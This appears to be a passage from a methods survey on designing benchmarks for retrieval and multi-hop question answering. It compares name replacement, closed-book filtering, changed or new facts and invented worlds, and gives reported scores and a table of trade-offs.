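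Automatic checks kept 32% of the drafts, and a trained annotator judged 87% of the surviving examples valid. The benchmark has 300 examples that the annotator approved and 700 that only passed the automatic checks. If those 700 have the same error rate, about 90 of them are faulty. The checks also required GPT-4o to reach the reference answer with the help of the editing plan. This favours questions that GPT-4o can solve, and GPT-4o had the highest overall exact-match score of the nine models tested.

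Peper and colleagues also asked the questions with the edited tables in place of the documents. GPT-4o scored 71.2% with the tables and 60.0% with the documents, which present the same facts as prose. This supports the concern that list-like text makes a benchmark easier, although Llama-3-8B scored higher with the documents (41.0%) than with the tables (35.8%).

Generated documents can also keep an unnatural order, that of the rows in the original table. When the researchers shuffled the documents, GPT-4o's score fell from 59.7% to 53.1%. They attribute the drop to relationships in time between the documents, but it also means that the row order was helping the model. A collection of real documents might not offer that help.

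MDBench's tables come from Wikipedia and can keep real names, so a model's memory can still help with unchanged facts or interfere with changed ones. The main results don't include a closed-book score.

In RECON, a program creates the events, the links between them and the answers, and a language model only puts each event into words. Another program then checks the times, names and evidence numbers. In a sample of 200 questions, most annotators agreed with the reference answer 86.3% of the time. GPT-5.1 answered 20.3% of the questions correctly from the written case files and 53.7% from the underlying structured data, which also shows how the facts depend on each other. Arya notes that models trained on similar generated stories may still have an advantage.

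### When real names should stay

All these methods assume that answering from memory makes the measurement invalid. If the finished system will be allowed to answer from memory, a benchmark with real names measures the right thing. A person who asks a research assistant where the director of Inception was born wants a correct answer, and doesn't need to care whether the assistant read it in a passage or remembered it.

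Real names are also necessary for testing whether a model knows when to search, because with invented names it would always be right to look everything up. He et al. let models choose between answering a sub-question directly and looking it up. GPT-4o answered directly for 93% of the sub-questions in the popularity part of the benchmark and 69% in the part with new facts. By the benchmark's standard, it chose correctly only 37% and 45% of the time, respectively, and the researchers suggest that it was overconfident. But the standard seems to depend on how popular or new a fact is, not on whether GPT-4o knew it, so some of the choices counted as wrong may have been sensible.

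A closed-book score should appear beside the named score, because the difference between them shows how much the documents add. Lin and colleagues measured this difference without replacing any names. On HybridRAG-Bench's governance set, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.6% without documents, 41.8% with a simple search, and 69.2% with the best retrieval system tested. The simple search therefore added nothing overall, while the best system added about 26 points.

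Real names are a poor choice if every answer must come from the documents, as in a legal or medical review that must cite its evidence. They also overstate the performance of a system that will mostly read about people and companies absent from the model's training data. For facts that change quickly, the benchmark should include cases where the document is newer than the training data.

### Choosing and combining the methods

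| Method | Best suited to | Source material | Cost | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing names | Testing how well a model combines facts in realistic documents | Items that don't depend on outside knowledge of the names | Moderate, mostly for checking | Long if each release has new names and the subjects are hard to recognise |
| Closed-book filter | Quickly improving an existing benchmark | More questions than the final benchmark needs | Low | Until a more knowledgeable model appears |
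| New facts | Testing search and reading on current information | A steady supply of new documents | Moderate, and repeated for each edition | Until the next training run |
| Obscure facts | Specialist subjects | Records that few other texts repeat | Low to moderate | Usually longer than for new facts, but shorter as models learn more |
| Changed facts | Testing whether a model follows documents over memory | Facts that appear in few places | High, because every context needs checking | Until the altered items enter training data |
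| Invented world, templates | Controlling the number of steps and documents | None | Very low once the program exists | Indefinite if each test uses a new world |
| Invented world, written by a language model | Controlled tests with more natural text | A database, or a program that creates the facts | Moderate | Long if the builder can generate new worlds |
| Real names with a closed-book score | Systems that may use what they know | Any | Low | Each new model needs its own closed-book run |

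For most existing benchmarks meant to test reading, replacing names is the best starting point because it keeps the real documents and their difficulties. The closed-book test should come after the replacement, because filtering first removes questions about famous subjects that new names could have made usable.

Replacing the names in new documents also works well. Recent events are harder to recognise under new names because models haven't read about them, and the new names still offer some protection once the documents enter training data.

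Combining changed facts with invented names, as CofCA does, doesn't test whether a model trusts documents over memory, because the model has no memory of Tarvin Oskell to contradict. The changed facts can still help if the model recognises the real person behind the invented name, because some of what it remembers will be wrong. They aren't worth the extra checking unless the naming tests show that models recognise many of the entities.

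Filtering and obscure facts work badly together because both push the benchmark towards subjects that few people ask about. An invented world is more useful alongside a benchmark of real documents than in place of one. If one model beats another on both, the regular style of the generated text is unlikely to explain its lead. If it wins only in the invented world, it may be good at following chains of facts but worse at reading ordinary prose.

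A builder with almost no budget can leave the benchmark unchanged and publish each model's closed-book result on every question. Models can still answer from memory, but readers can take that into account.
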